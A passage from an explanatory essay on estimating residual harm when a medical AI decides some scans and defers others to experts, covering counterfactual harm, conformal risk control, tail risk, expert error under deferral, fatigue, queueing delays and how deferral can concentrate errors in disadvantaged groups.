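Clinicians are expensive, so an operator may want a language model to judge severity. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) tested this in an audit of AI systems that made decisions at successive stages of 300 medical cases. A judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated the potential harm of each decision from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more counted as potentially unsafe. For a sample of cases, three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated every decision, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements.

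The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinical reference. Even when the judge rated the harm severe, the clinicians chose a lower level 71% of the time. An operator who relied on this judge would have reported about twice as many potentially unsafe decisions as the clinicians found.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the harm was at least moderate was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95.5% concordance among physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues is a looser measure. It counts three ratings as concordant if they fall within three adjacent points of the nine-point scale, and it does not correct for chance.

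The automated grader that Wu and colleagues used agreed with physicians much better, at about 0.80 on a similar scale, but its task was easier. Physicians had already rated the harm of each action, so the grader only had to identify which actions the advice contained. This suggests that an operator could have clinicians decide in advance how serious each type of error is, and use software to count how often each type occurs. If software must judge severity itself, clinicians should rate a random sample of the same decisions, and the operator should use their ratings to correct the total, as Chen and colleagues did.

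### Harm compared with what would have happened otherwise

Weighted harm includes patients whose disease an expert would also have missed, whereas counterfactual harm leaves them out. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a formula that compares the actual outcome with the outcome under a default action. If U measures how well things turn out for the person, then

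harm = max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}

benefit = max{0, U(actual) − U(default)}

An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected outcome minus that of the default. Two actions can therefore have the same expected outcome but do different amounts of harm.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but the first harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of all patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it. According to the paper, doctors consistently prefer the first treatment. A hospital that shares this preference can count counterfactual harm more heavily than an equal benefit. Someone who cares only about a patient's chance of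 survival has no reason to do so, because both treatments offer the same chance.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) includes a default level of well-being in its formal definition of harm, and the choice of default can change who counts as harmed. If the default is an expert reading, a patient whose disease the model missed is harmed when an expert would have caught it. If the default is no screening, a miss harms the patient only if false reassurance delays a diagnosis, but a false alarm still does harm. An operator replacing an existing expert service should normally use that service as the default.

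*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) divides each type of error into those the unaided decision-maker would have avoided and those that would have happened anyway. The rest of the calculation depends on the number of errors in each group.

#### What the totals leave unknown

The hospital knows that the model misses disease in 40 patients and that experts would miss it in 15, but it does not know how many patients are in both groups.

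| Invented example | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by both | 15 patients | 0 |
| Missed by the model, caught by an expert | 25 | 40 |
| Caught by the model, missed by an expert | 0 | 15 |

Automation therefore harms between 25 and 40 patients through missed disease and benefits between 0 and 15. The upper figures are possible only if at least 55 of the 7,000 patients have the disease. Only the difference, which is always 25, can be determined from the totals.

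False alarms add to the uncertainty, because the model might alarm up to 100 healthy people whom an expert would have cleared. At a weight of 20, the total counterfactual harm is between 25 × 20 = 500 and 40 × 20 + 100 = 900, and the benefit is between 35 and 435. Harm exceeds benefit by 465, the difference between the two weighted totals, regardless of how the errors overlap.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that more data of the same kind would not narrow such a range. Even a perfectly run experiment shows each person's outcome under only one option, so it can establish how many people would have a given outcome under each option, but usually not how many would have it under both. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) relies on the same limit when it divides harm between causal routes.

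Information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose that 20 of the diseased patients have a form of the disease that the model never detects. Experts would miss 12 of them and catch the other 8, so exactly 8 are harmed. Among the remaining patients, the model misses 20 and experts would miss 3, so between 17 and 20 are harmed. The total is now 25 to 28 instead of 25 to 40. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that dividing patients into two well-chosen groups is enough to reach the best possible value of either end of the range, though each end may need a different pair of groups.

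A hospital can avoid this limit with a random blind audit, which uses confirmed diagnoses to check how the model and an expert each read the same scan. A drug trial has no equivalent, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. The range of 25 to 40 applies when the two error rates come from different scans, or when a report gives totals without the overlap.

### Limiting counterfactual harm before launch

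*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to keep counterfactual harm below a chosen limit. The system it studies gives advice instead of deferring. A model produces a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and a person must choose from it. The list helps when it removes wrong answers that would have tempted the person, but it causes counterfactual harm when someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the list.

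They estimate this harm from decisions that people made without the system, which requires an assumption about how people use a shorter list. The stronger version, counterfactual monotonicity, is that a person who would choose correctly from a longer list would also choose correctly from a shorter one that still contains the right answer. Harm then occurs only when the person was right alone and the list leaves out the right answer, and these cases can be counted from the unaided decisions. But no experiment can test the assumption, because no one can observe the same person making both choices about the same case in identical circumstances.

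The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is that people are on average at least as accurate with the shorter list. Researchers can test this assumption, but it gives only a range for the harm. For example, suppose people judge 1,000 images alone and get 770 right. The lists omit the right answer for 20 of those 770, and include it for 200 of the 230 that people got wrong. Under the stronger assumption, the harm is 2%. Under the weaker one, it could be from 2% to 22%, because the lists could cause up to 200 more errors if they also corrected at least as many. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range was often wide in their own data.

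They set the length of the lists using conformal risk control, which keeps the harm below the limit on average. They tested it on noisy photographs in 16 classes. In one dataset, 145 people had judged the images without lists, so the researchers had to model how they would use one. In another, 2,751 people had chosen from lists. Every system that left out any answers did some harm. In the first dataset, the settings that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so an operator who wanted to meet that limit would have to accept more errors overall. The researchers treated all wrong answers as equally harmful, and they note that results from one set of photographs may not apply to medicine.

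Deferral is simpler in one respect, because an automated decision is like a list with one answer, and nobody chooses from it. Counterfactual harm occurs exactly when the model is wrong and the expert would have been right. A hospital can count these cases without either assumption about lists if it has past scans that experts read before automation, and if experts would read those scans the same way today.

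It can then apply conformal risk control to the count. With 1,000 past scans and a limit of 0.3%, the threshold must leave at most two automated scans that the model misread and the expert read correctly, since (2 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.3%. If a miss has a weight of 20, the added 1 becomes 20, because the next scan might be a miss. The limit then cannot be set below about 0.02 units of harm per scan with only 1,000 scans.

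### Rare and very large losses

An average can hide a small chance of a disaster. Imagine two systems whose weighted harm averages 900 a year. The first does 900 every year. The second does 400 in 19 years out of 20, but in the other year a fault affects thousands of scans and the harm is 10,400.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of years. For that 5%, it is 900 for the first system and 10,400 for the second. For the worst 10% of years, the second system's CVaR is (10,400 + 400)/2 = 5,400. Anyone who reports CVaR has to state the share of cases, the period and the unit of loss, because each changes the result.

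CVaR can also be calculated over patients rather than years. Kallus describes it as the average effect on the worst-affected share of people. He shows that when each outcome is either good or bad, CVaR depends only on the average effect and the share of people made worse off, so it adds no information beyond those two figures. It is more useful when some harms are much more severe than others.

Few operators have enough data to estimate the harm in the worst years. Twenty years of records contain only one year in the worst 5%, and no new system has been running that long. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, recommends estimating this harm only where there is a defensible distribution of losses. Otherwise, it recommends that the operator describe a severe but plausible event and calculate its harm without giving it a probability.

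For the hospital, such an event might be a faulty update that makes the model clear every scan from one machine. If staff notice after 1,000 scans, and 60 of those patients have the disease, the harm is 60 × 20 = 1,200, more than the 900 in an ordinary year. Noticing after 250 scans would reduce the expected harm to about 300.

Operators can underestimate the chance of these events by assuming that safeguards fail independently. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, multiplying gives a 2% chance that both fail. Srivastava points out that without evidence of independence, the chance could be anything from 0 to 10%. For instance, a model and a monitoring tool that rely on the same confidence score may fail on the same scans.

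### Harm that no error count contains

A common way to calculate expected loss is to multiply three quantities. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write it as

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average severity of the harm

For the missed diseases, the chance of a failure is 40/7,000. Suppose that 80% of the missed patients come to harm before another doctor finds the disease, and that the average severity for them is 25. The expected loss is then 0.114 per scan, or 800 over all 7,000 scans. The weight of 20 per miss used earlier is 0.8 × 25. Separating the chance of harm from its severity is useful because a hospital can sometimes reduce the harm from a miss without improving the model, for example by telling cleared patients which symptoms should bring them back.

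Each factor needs its own evidence, which a single incident cannot provide. Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error. They divide the loss by the product of an assumed 0.9 chance of harm and an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 0.98. But the loss from a single bad day is not an expected loss, so this result does not show how often such software fails.

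The formula also assumes that harm requires a failure. Srivastava drops that assumption in *R-BED* and separates three routes to harm:

- failure, in which the system does something wrong and the mistake reaches a person;
- intended behaviour, in which the system does what it should and someone is harmed anyway;
- misuse, in which someone uses the system for a purpose it was not meant for.

Cancer screening can do harm through overdiagnosis even when it works as intended. The patient has unnecessary surgery, but an error count records a success because the scan did show cancer. Deferral can also do harm without any wrong decision if a patient gets worse while waiting for an expert.

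Other harm comes from the rule that defines a correct decision. Suppose a benefits agency stops payments when a form is late, and its system applies the rule to a claimant who was in hospital. If the agency measures accuracy against the rule, it will count this decision as correct. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that even a rule with high average accuracy should not be presumed suitable for a particular person. They say the care taken to check whether someone is an exception should match the harm the decision could do. They compare this with a 1976 ruling in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because courts had to consider the individual offender.

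Their argument supports stricter thresholds for more harmful decisions, but a confidence score will identify only some of the exceptions. The benefits system has no record of the hospital stay, so the stay cannot lower its confidence score. The agency would have to let claimants supply the missing facts before payments stop, or send every such decision to a person.

An evaluation that scores only the final decision can also miss harm. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, 55.2% of the hospital cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with the potential for moderate or severe harm (95% interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The most common problem was omitting an urgent action. The cases were replayed from past records, so no patient was exposed to these decisions. When a system acts several times on one case, evaluators need to rate the harm of each action separately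 from whether it was medically justified, because an unnecessary blood test may be harmless and a justified treatment can carry real risk.

Misuse is the hardest of the three to estimate from past cases. If an insurer obtained the hospital's disease scores and used them to raise premiums, patients could be harmed even if every score were accurate. Srivastava estimates the loss from misuse by multiplying the chance of an attempt, the chance that it succeeds, and the severity of the harm. The chance of an attempt changes as people learn how a system works, so last year's figure may be a poor guide.

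An event can belong to more than one route. If a fraudster learns which claims a benefits agency never reviews, a false payment is both misuse and a failure. If failures cause 900 units of harm and misuse causes 200, and the operator does not know how much they overlap, the total lies between 900 and 1,100. *R-BED* does not combine harms of different kinds, such as injury and loss of privacy, into one score. It is an untested proposal by a single researcher, but an operator can use the three routes as a checklist without adopting the rest.

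### Residual risk under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a risk management process throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and control those it cannot eliminate. It must then judge the remaining risk, which the Act calls residual risk, acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act sets no numerical limit, but it defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an error rate alone cannot meet the requirement.

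These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Residual risk in the Act is broader than residual harm in automated decisions. It covers the whole system, including deferred cases, as well as misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A hospital's supplier could use the weighted harm of 900 as one part of its assessment, but it would also have to consider the experts' mistakes on the 3,000 deferred scans and harm that involves no error.

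## Measuring how experts decide the deferred cases

In the invented example, experts get 450 of the 3,000 deferred scans wrong, or 15%. A hospital is more likely to know its experts' error rate over all scans, which is 6%. If it applied that average to the deferred scans, it would predict 180 errors instead of 450 and put system risk at 3.2% instead of 5.9%. It would also overestimate the benefit of deferral. The model is wrong on 22% of these scans, so the hospital would expect every 100 deferrals to prevent 16 errors, when they prevent 7.

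### Why deferred cases have a higher error rate

The threshold picks out scans that are hard for the model, and many of those are hard for people too. The fewer scans the hospital defers, the harder those scans tend to be. In the example, experts are wrong on 6.0% of scans when they read all 10,000, on 7.3% when the hospital defers 8,000, and on 15% when it defers 3,000. A hospital that moves its threshold therefore needs a new figure for expert error.

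In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians working without AI chose the wrong treatment 24% of the time on conditions where a diagnostic model was mostly right, and 38% of the time where it was mostly wrong. A good deferral rule would pass them the conditions where the model was mostly wrong, so their average error rate of about 27% over all the conditions would understate their error rate on deferred cases.

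Bondi, Koster and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2022 experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. People who did not see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images that the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, the latter no better than guessing. The researchers had tuned their deferral rule on past labels from volunteers, who were 96.1% accurate. Those volunteers were different people who had labelled a different selection of images, so difficulty alone may not explain the drop. Still, using the 96.1% figure to predict accuracy on the deferred images would have given a far too high estimate.

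### What clinicians did when the AI abstained

Even an error rate measured on the cases the system would defer can mislead if experts decided them without the deferral system. The CoDoC simulations reused such decisions. This reuse assumes that asking an expert does not change the expert's answer, an assumption that *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly.

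Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients with acute respiratory failure. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses. Acute respiratory failure has three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, so every case needs three yes-or-no treatment decisions.

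Each clinician decided nine cases in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two versions of a diagnostic tool. The first version showed 125 clinicians a score from 0 to 100 for all three conditions. The second showed 134 clinicians the same scores, except that it withheld 28 of the tool's 135 predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Only about a tenth of the withheld predictions were correct. Before they could continue, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the tool had ruled the condition out.

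The table covers only decisions on those 28 predictions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working without AI.

| Outcome | No AI | All predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted (false negatives) | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
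| Diagnosis, false positives | 28% | 44%* | 21% |
| Diagnosis, false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. With the predictions withheld, clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they had without AI, but they omitted 42% of needed treatments, up from 31%. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition.

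A change of this kind may not show in the total error rate. In the running example, suppose that 300 of the 3,000 deferred scans show disease, and that unaided experts miss 90 of them and raise 360 false alarms. If a deferral message makes experts less likely to report disease, they might miss 120 and raise 330 false alarms. They still make 450 errors, but with a miss weighted at 20, the harm rises by 26%, from 2,160 to 2,730.

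#### How firm the result is

Before collecting data, Jabbour and colleagues had registered diagnostic accuracy, not treatment accuracy, as their main outcome. Abstention returned clinicians' diagnostic accuracy almost to its starting level (62% compared with 63%). Like omitted treatments, missed diagnoses rose, from 39% to 46%, but this rise was not significant.

The drop in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not significant either. The 95% intervals are wide (47% to 75% without AI, 40% to 69% with abstention), so the experiment neither establishes a loss of accuracy nor rules one out. The researchers report tests only against the cases without AI, so they also give no test for the gain from 50% to 55%.

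A more serious problem is that the cases without AI always came first. Clinicians were randomized only to a version of the tool. The two groups omitted needed treatments at almost the same rate, 41% and 42%, and the increase appears only in comparison with the earlier cases. Haste or boredom late in the survey could explain part of it. Omissions did not increase when the tool's predictions were correct, which is evidence against a general decline in performance, but the correct advice could have offset such a decline. A third group that decided all nine cases without AI would have separated the effect of the tool from the effect of case order.

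The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions the tool withheld, so they could study the effect of abstention without the flaws of a particular confidence score. In a real system, the wrong predictions aren't known in advance. The model in the running example is right on 78% of the scans it defers, so experts there would see a different mix of cases and might learn to interpret a deferral differently.

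Finally, the clinicians made every decision themselves, so the tool only gave advice, and sometimes gave none. The survey put no patient at risk, and about nine in ten participants worked at academic hospitals. The result is a good reason to measure false negatives under deferral, but a hospital should not assume from it that its own miss rate would rise by 11 points.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check on their understanding, or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Omitted treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, and from 35% to 37% among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians and more men.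 If experience explains the difference, the effect may fade with training or use, so a hospital should measure again after a few months.

### Why the wildlife experiment came out differently

Bondi and colleagues found that telling people the model had deferred made them more accurate. Each of the 198 participants judged 80 images, all deferred by the model. For each image, the participant saw a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither.

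Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with the deferral notice alone, a significant improvement. The published averages imply about 56% with the prediction alone and about 59% with both the prediction and the notice. The prediction lowered accuracy most when it was wrong. On those images, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other messages.

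Both experiments therefore found that wrong predictions mislead people. They disagree about the deferral notice, and several differences in design could explain why:

- **What the person could see.** A wildlife image needed one answer, and the notice concerned that answer. The clinicians had three related conditions to judge, and usually saw scores for some of them beside the notice for another.
- **The comparison.** Bondi and colleagues compared deferred images with and without the notice, after everyone had practised with the AI. Jabbour and colleagues compared abstention with cases decided before the clinicians had seen the tool.
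- **The outcome.** The wildlife accuracies combine missed animals with false alarms. Half the images contained an animal, so a shift towards answering "no animal" could have raised misses and lowered false alarms without changing accuracy.
- **The people.** The participants were members of the public in one experiment and trained clinicians in the other.

Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder because it suggested that the image was difficult. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the tool abstained, but their accuracy did not improve. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their own result would hold for other datasets or levels of expertise. They also chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half, and many models would be right more often than that on the cases they defer.

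Hiding the model's prediction on deferred cases seems the safer default for now. The wording of the notice is harder to settle from two experiments, so a hospital would do better to test different wordings on its own staff.

### When experts cannot read every deferred case

Experts may not have time to read every deferred scan. In the running example, the deferral rate is 30%, or 3,000 scans. If experts have time for only 2,400, the hospital might let the model decide the other 600. The model is wrong on 22% of the deferred scans and experts on 15%, so if the 600 are typical of the deferred scans, this adds 600 × 0.07 = 42 errors and raises system risk from 5.9% to 6.3%.

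The effect on automated decisions is much larger. Coverage rises from 70% to 76%. The model makes 132 errors on the 600 scans, which raises the number of automated errors from 140 to 272 and selective risk from 2.0% to 3.6%. A hospital that calculated residual harm only from the scans it meant to automate would miss nearly half of the automated errors.

The number of added errors also depends on which scans revert to the model. If the worklist closes at a fixed hour, the last scans to arrive revert. The hospital could instead return the scans on which experts have the smallest advantage over the model. If the model were wrong on 10% of those 600 scans and experts on 9%, the shortage would add only 6 errors.

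Another response is for the experts to read faster. If they read 2,400 of the 3,000 scans at their normal pace and return the other 600 to the model, the experts make 360 errors and the model makes 132, for a total of 492. Reading all 3,000 faster produces fewer errors only if the experts' error rate stays below 492/3,000, or 16.4%, which is just 1.4 percentage points above their 15% rate at the normal pace.

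### Tired experts

Experts' accuracy can also change over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms in a workshop. Specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, or about 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* uses, as a check, another study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Both studies measured real radiologists, but a difference between times of day does not by itself show that tiredness was the cause.

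Because experts tire, their error rate depends on how much the system defers. Suppose the 15% in the running example is made up of 14% on the first 2,400 scans and 19% on the last 600. Returning those 600 scans to the model would then add only 18 errors, not the 42 calculated from the average. To decide whether to defer more, the hospital needs the error rate on the last scans of the day rather than the average.

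*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer* accounts for expert fatigue in the deferral rule. Its simulated expert improves briefly while warming up, then becomes slightly less accurate with each case the system defers. The system counts the cases the expert has read and defers fewer when the expert's accuracy has probably dropped.

When experts tired quickly, the method averaged 71.7% accuracy on a set of photographs across all levels of coverage, compared with 67.5% for the best method that ignored fatigue. When experts barely tired, the figures were 79.7% and 77.3%, and sharing the work no longer beat both the model alone and the experts alone. The earlier finding that it did so at every intermediate coverage therefore depends on how quickly the experts are assumed to tire.

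No real person took part in these tests. The check against mammography applied the published decline to simulated readers of colon tissue images, which are a different dataset. The simulation also assumes that every case is equally tiring.

Mou and colleagues allow for drift of any shape, including recovery after a break. One version of their system learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a session. Another uses a recurrent neural network, which processes cases in order and takes into account whether the expert's recent decisions were correct.

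Most of their experts are simulated too, but one test replayed the answers of three real people who had labelled photographs. Compared with a system that ignored time, the network raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance. All three tests used the order in which people had answered, but none of them was working with the system, so we don't know how they would have responded to its deferrals.

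In the chest X-ray test, the researchers took a curve from a study of tired radiology residents and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of the gain does not predict what a hospital would gain. They say they have not validated their experiments with real clinicians or moderators.

Most of the benefit in the photograph test came from the usual pattern over a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's correctness reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, but the system can get it only on deferred cases, after someone has verified the decision. If the system classifies an expert as tired and almost stops deferring, it may not detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

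A system that adapts in this way automates more cases when it predicts that experts will do badly, so the error rate on automated cases may rise late in a shift, as it can on short-staffed days. Mou and colleagues also warn that managers could use the records of correctness to monitor individual staff.

### Queues and the harm of waiting

Experts have time to read 2,400 of the 3,000 scans deferred each year. If the other 600 stay in the queue instead of reverting to the model, they add no automated errors, but patients wait longer. The backlog grows by 600 scans every year, so a scan deferred at the end of the first year waits about three months, and one deferred at the end of the second waits about six.

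Long waits can develop even when experts have enough time on average, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one expert and random arrivals and reading times, the average wait before a reading starts is u/(1 − u) times the average reading time, where u is the share of the expert's time in use. At 80% use, the wait is 4 reading times, and at 95% it is 19. A hospital that raises its threshold when its experts are already busy can therefore make the queue much longer with few extra deferrals.

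Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how a deferral rule should respond to the queue. They charge a price for a wrong automated answer, a price for each review, and a holding cost for every period that a case waits. The system should defer only if

expected cost of the model's error > cost of review + expected increase in future waiting costs

The right-hand side grows with the queue, so the system defers fewer cases as the queue gets longer. The main experiments assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 to each period that a case waits, and experts complete a case in 35% of periods. With these values, at the end of the run, when no more cases will arrive, the system should defer a case if its chance of error is above 31% when the queue is empty, or above 73% when five cases are waiting.

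These experiments use real answers from language models, but they simulate the queue and assume that experts are always right. If experts were wrong 15% of the time, deferral would be justified in even fewer cases. The holding cost of 0.03 is a chosen setting, so it isn't evidence of how much delay harms patients.

A hospital has to estimate the harm of waiting from its own field. In an invented example, a three-month wait harms 5% of the 300 patients with disease among the 3,000 deferred, each by half as much as a missed disease. With a miss weighted at 20 and a false alarm at 1, the wait does 300 × 0.05 × 10 = 150 units of harm. If returning 600 scans to the model would add 10 misses and 32 false alarms, or 232 units, waiting is less harmful. If a six-month wait harmed 10% of the patients, it would do 300 units, and the hospital should return the scans to the model or hire more readers.

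Waiting harms some patients more than others, and error counts don't include this harm. Reading the scans with the highest estimated risk first can reduce it without more expert time, but low-risk patients will wait longer. The average wait doesn't show these differences, so the hospital should also report the share of patients who waited longer than the clinical limit.

The effect of deferral on waiting times also depends on what it is compared with. Deferral makes 3,000 patients wait who would not have to if a model decided every scan immediately, but it may shorten everyone's wait compared with a service in which the same experts read all 10,000 scans. A hospital replacing an expert service should compare the new waits with the old ones.

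### A protocol for measuring expert error

The hospital needs the experts' error rate under the conditions in which they will work:

1. **Use deferred cases.** Draw a random sample from the scans that the system defers at its actual threshold. Before launch, the hospital can run the model in the background and record which scans it would have deferred.
2. **Use the real interface.** Experts should see the same notice, images and patient records as in routine work. To learn what the notice does, assign some deferred scans at random to appear as ordinary scans with no notice. Experts read every scan either way, so no patient loses a reading.
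3. **Keep the real workload.** Measure during normal shifts, with the usual targets and interruptions. Record the time of day, how many scans the expert had already read and how long each scan had waited. Count any scans that reverted to the model as automated decisions.
4. **Get blind reference labels.** As in an audit of automated cases, a panel that sees neither the expert's decision nor the model's should establish the correct diagnosis, including for patients whom the expert cleared.
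5. **Report misses and false alarms separately.** Give an interval for each, and compare early readings with late ones.

Estimating the miss rate takes a larger sample than estimating the overall error rate. If experts are wrong on 60 of 400 deferred scans, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 19%. But if only 40 of the scans are from patients with the disease and the experts miss 12, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with an interval of about 17% to 47%. Narrowing that to 5 points either side would take more than 320 patients with the disease, and the hospital in the example defers only 300 a year.

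Testing the notice requires even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%, the hospital would need about 360 patients with the disease in each group. Several hospitals using the same software could pool their results. A single hospital could use stored scans with a higher share of disease, although experts may diagnose disease more readily once they notice how common it is.

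Until it has such data, the hospital can calculate system risk for a range of expert error rates. In the running example, deferral stops reducing errors once experts are wrong on more than 22% of the deferred scans. With 60 errors in 400, the upper end of the interval is 19%, so the hospital can be fairly confident that deferral reduces errors at its current threshold and workload. If it changes either, it should measure the experts again.

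## Who bears the remaining errors

Deferral can lower the overall error rate while concentrating the remaining errors in one group of people. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 invented scans come from group A and 2,000 from group B. The totals are the same as before.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors if the model decided every scan | 480 (6%) | 320 (16%) | 800 (8%) |
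| Deferred scans | 2,000 (25%) | 1,000 (50%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Automated scans | 6,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Automated errors | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Selective risk | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| Joint risk | 0.75% | 4% | 1.4% |

With full automation, B's error rate is 10 percentage points higher than A's, or 2.7 times as high. Among the decisions still automated after deferral, B's rate is 7 points higher than A's but 8 times as high. B has a fifth of the scans, and deferral raises its share of the automated errors from 40% to 57%.

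### What the comparisons mean for a patient in group B

The gap measures the extra harm, which is 7 more errors per 100 automated decisions in group B than in group A. The ratio reflects how unevenly the two groups benefited, since A's error rate fell to a sixth of its earlier level and B's only to a half. Rates of 0.01% and 0.08% would also have a ratio of 8, even though both are tiny, so a hospital should publish the two rates and not just a comparison of them.

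When the model decides a group B patient's scan, the result has an 8% chance of being wrong. Before the scan, a patient in group B has a 4% chance of receiving a wrong result that no expert sees, compared with 0.75% for a patient in group A.

The service's overall effect on group B also depends on the experts, who get 450 of the 3,000 deferred scans wrong. The table shows two ways of dividing those errors between the groups.

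| Invented example | Expert error, A | Expert error, B | System risk, A | System risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts equally accurate on both groups | 15% | 15% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Experts less accurate on group B | 10% | 25% | 3.25% | 16.5% |

The hospital's system risk is 5.9% in both rows. In the first row, deferral lowers group B's error rate by 4.5 points from its level under full automation, but group A's by only 1.5. In the second row, patients in group B would have been slightly better off if the model had decided all their scans.

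A comparison with experts working alone can miss a similar problem. Experts would make 150 errors on the 7,000 automated scans, 10 more than the model. If 110 of those errors were in group A and 40 in group B, automation would prevent 50 errors in group A and add 40 in group B.

### Why deferral can help the worst-served group least

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured how deferring low-confidence cases affects different groups. They used five datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the model had to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model may learn to rely on tubes and other devices. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no device, some of whom may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

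The researchers divided each dataset into groups by correct answer and misleading feature, then raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the group that was worst off without deferral often gained little or nothing.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
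| Waterbirds | Type of bird in photographs | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

In CelebA, the worst group was usually blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, and more confident predictions for the worst group were more likely to be wrong. In MultiNLI, cutting average coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The gap between the two groups' error rates grew from 12 percentage points to 20, and the ratio from 1.5 to 5. Confidence scores from Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

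These datasets are severe tests because earlier work had found shortcuts in them, and Jones and colleagues resampled the X-ray training data so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of images. The same mechanism should occur in hospitals, but its effects may not be the same size.

They explain the mechanism with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus that confidence when its answer is wrong. On their scale, confidence is zero when two possible answers are equally likely. A threshold t defers every case with a margin between −t and t, so the accuracy of the automated decisions is

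share of margins above t / (share above t + share below −t)

For an invented illustration, suppose that the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Group | Centre of the curve | Error rate without deferral | Error rate at t = 1 | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.56 | 6% | 0.7% | 28% |
| B | 1.00 | 16% | 4.4% | 48% |
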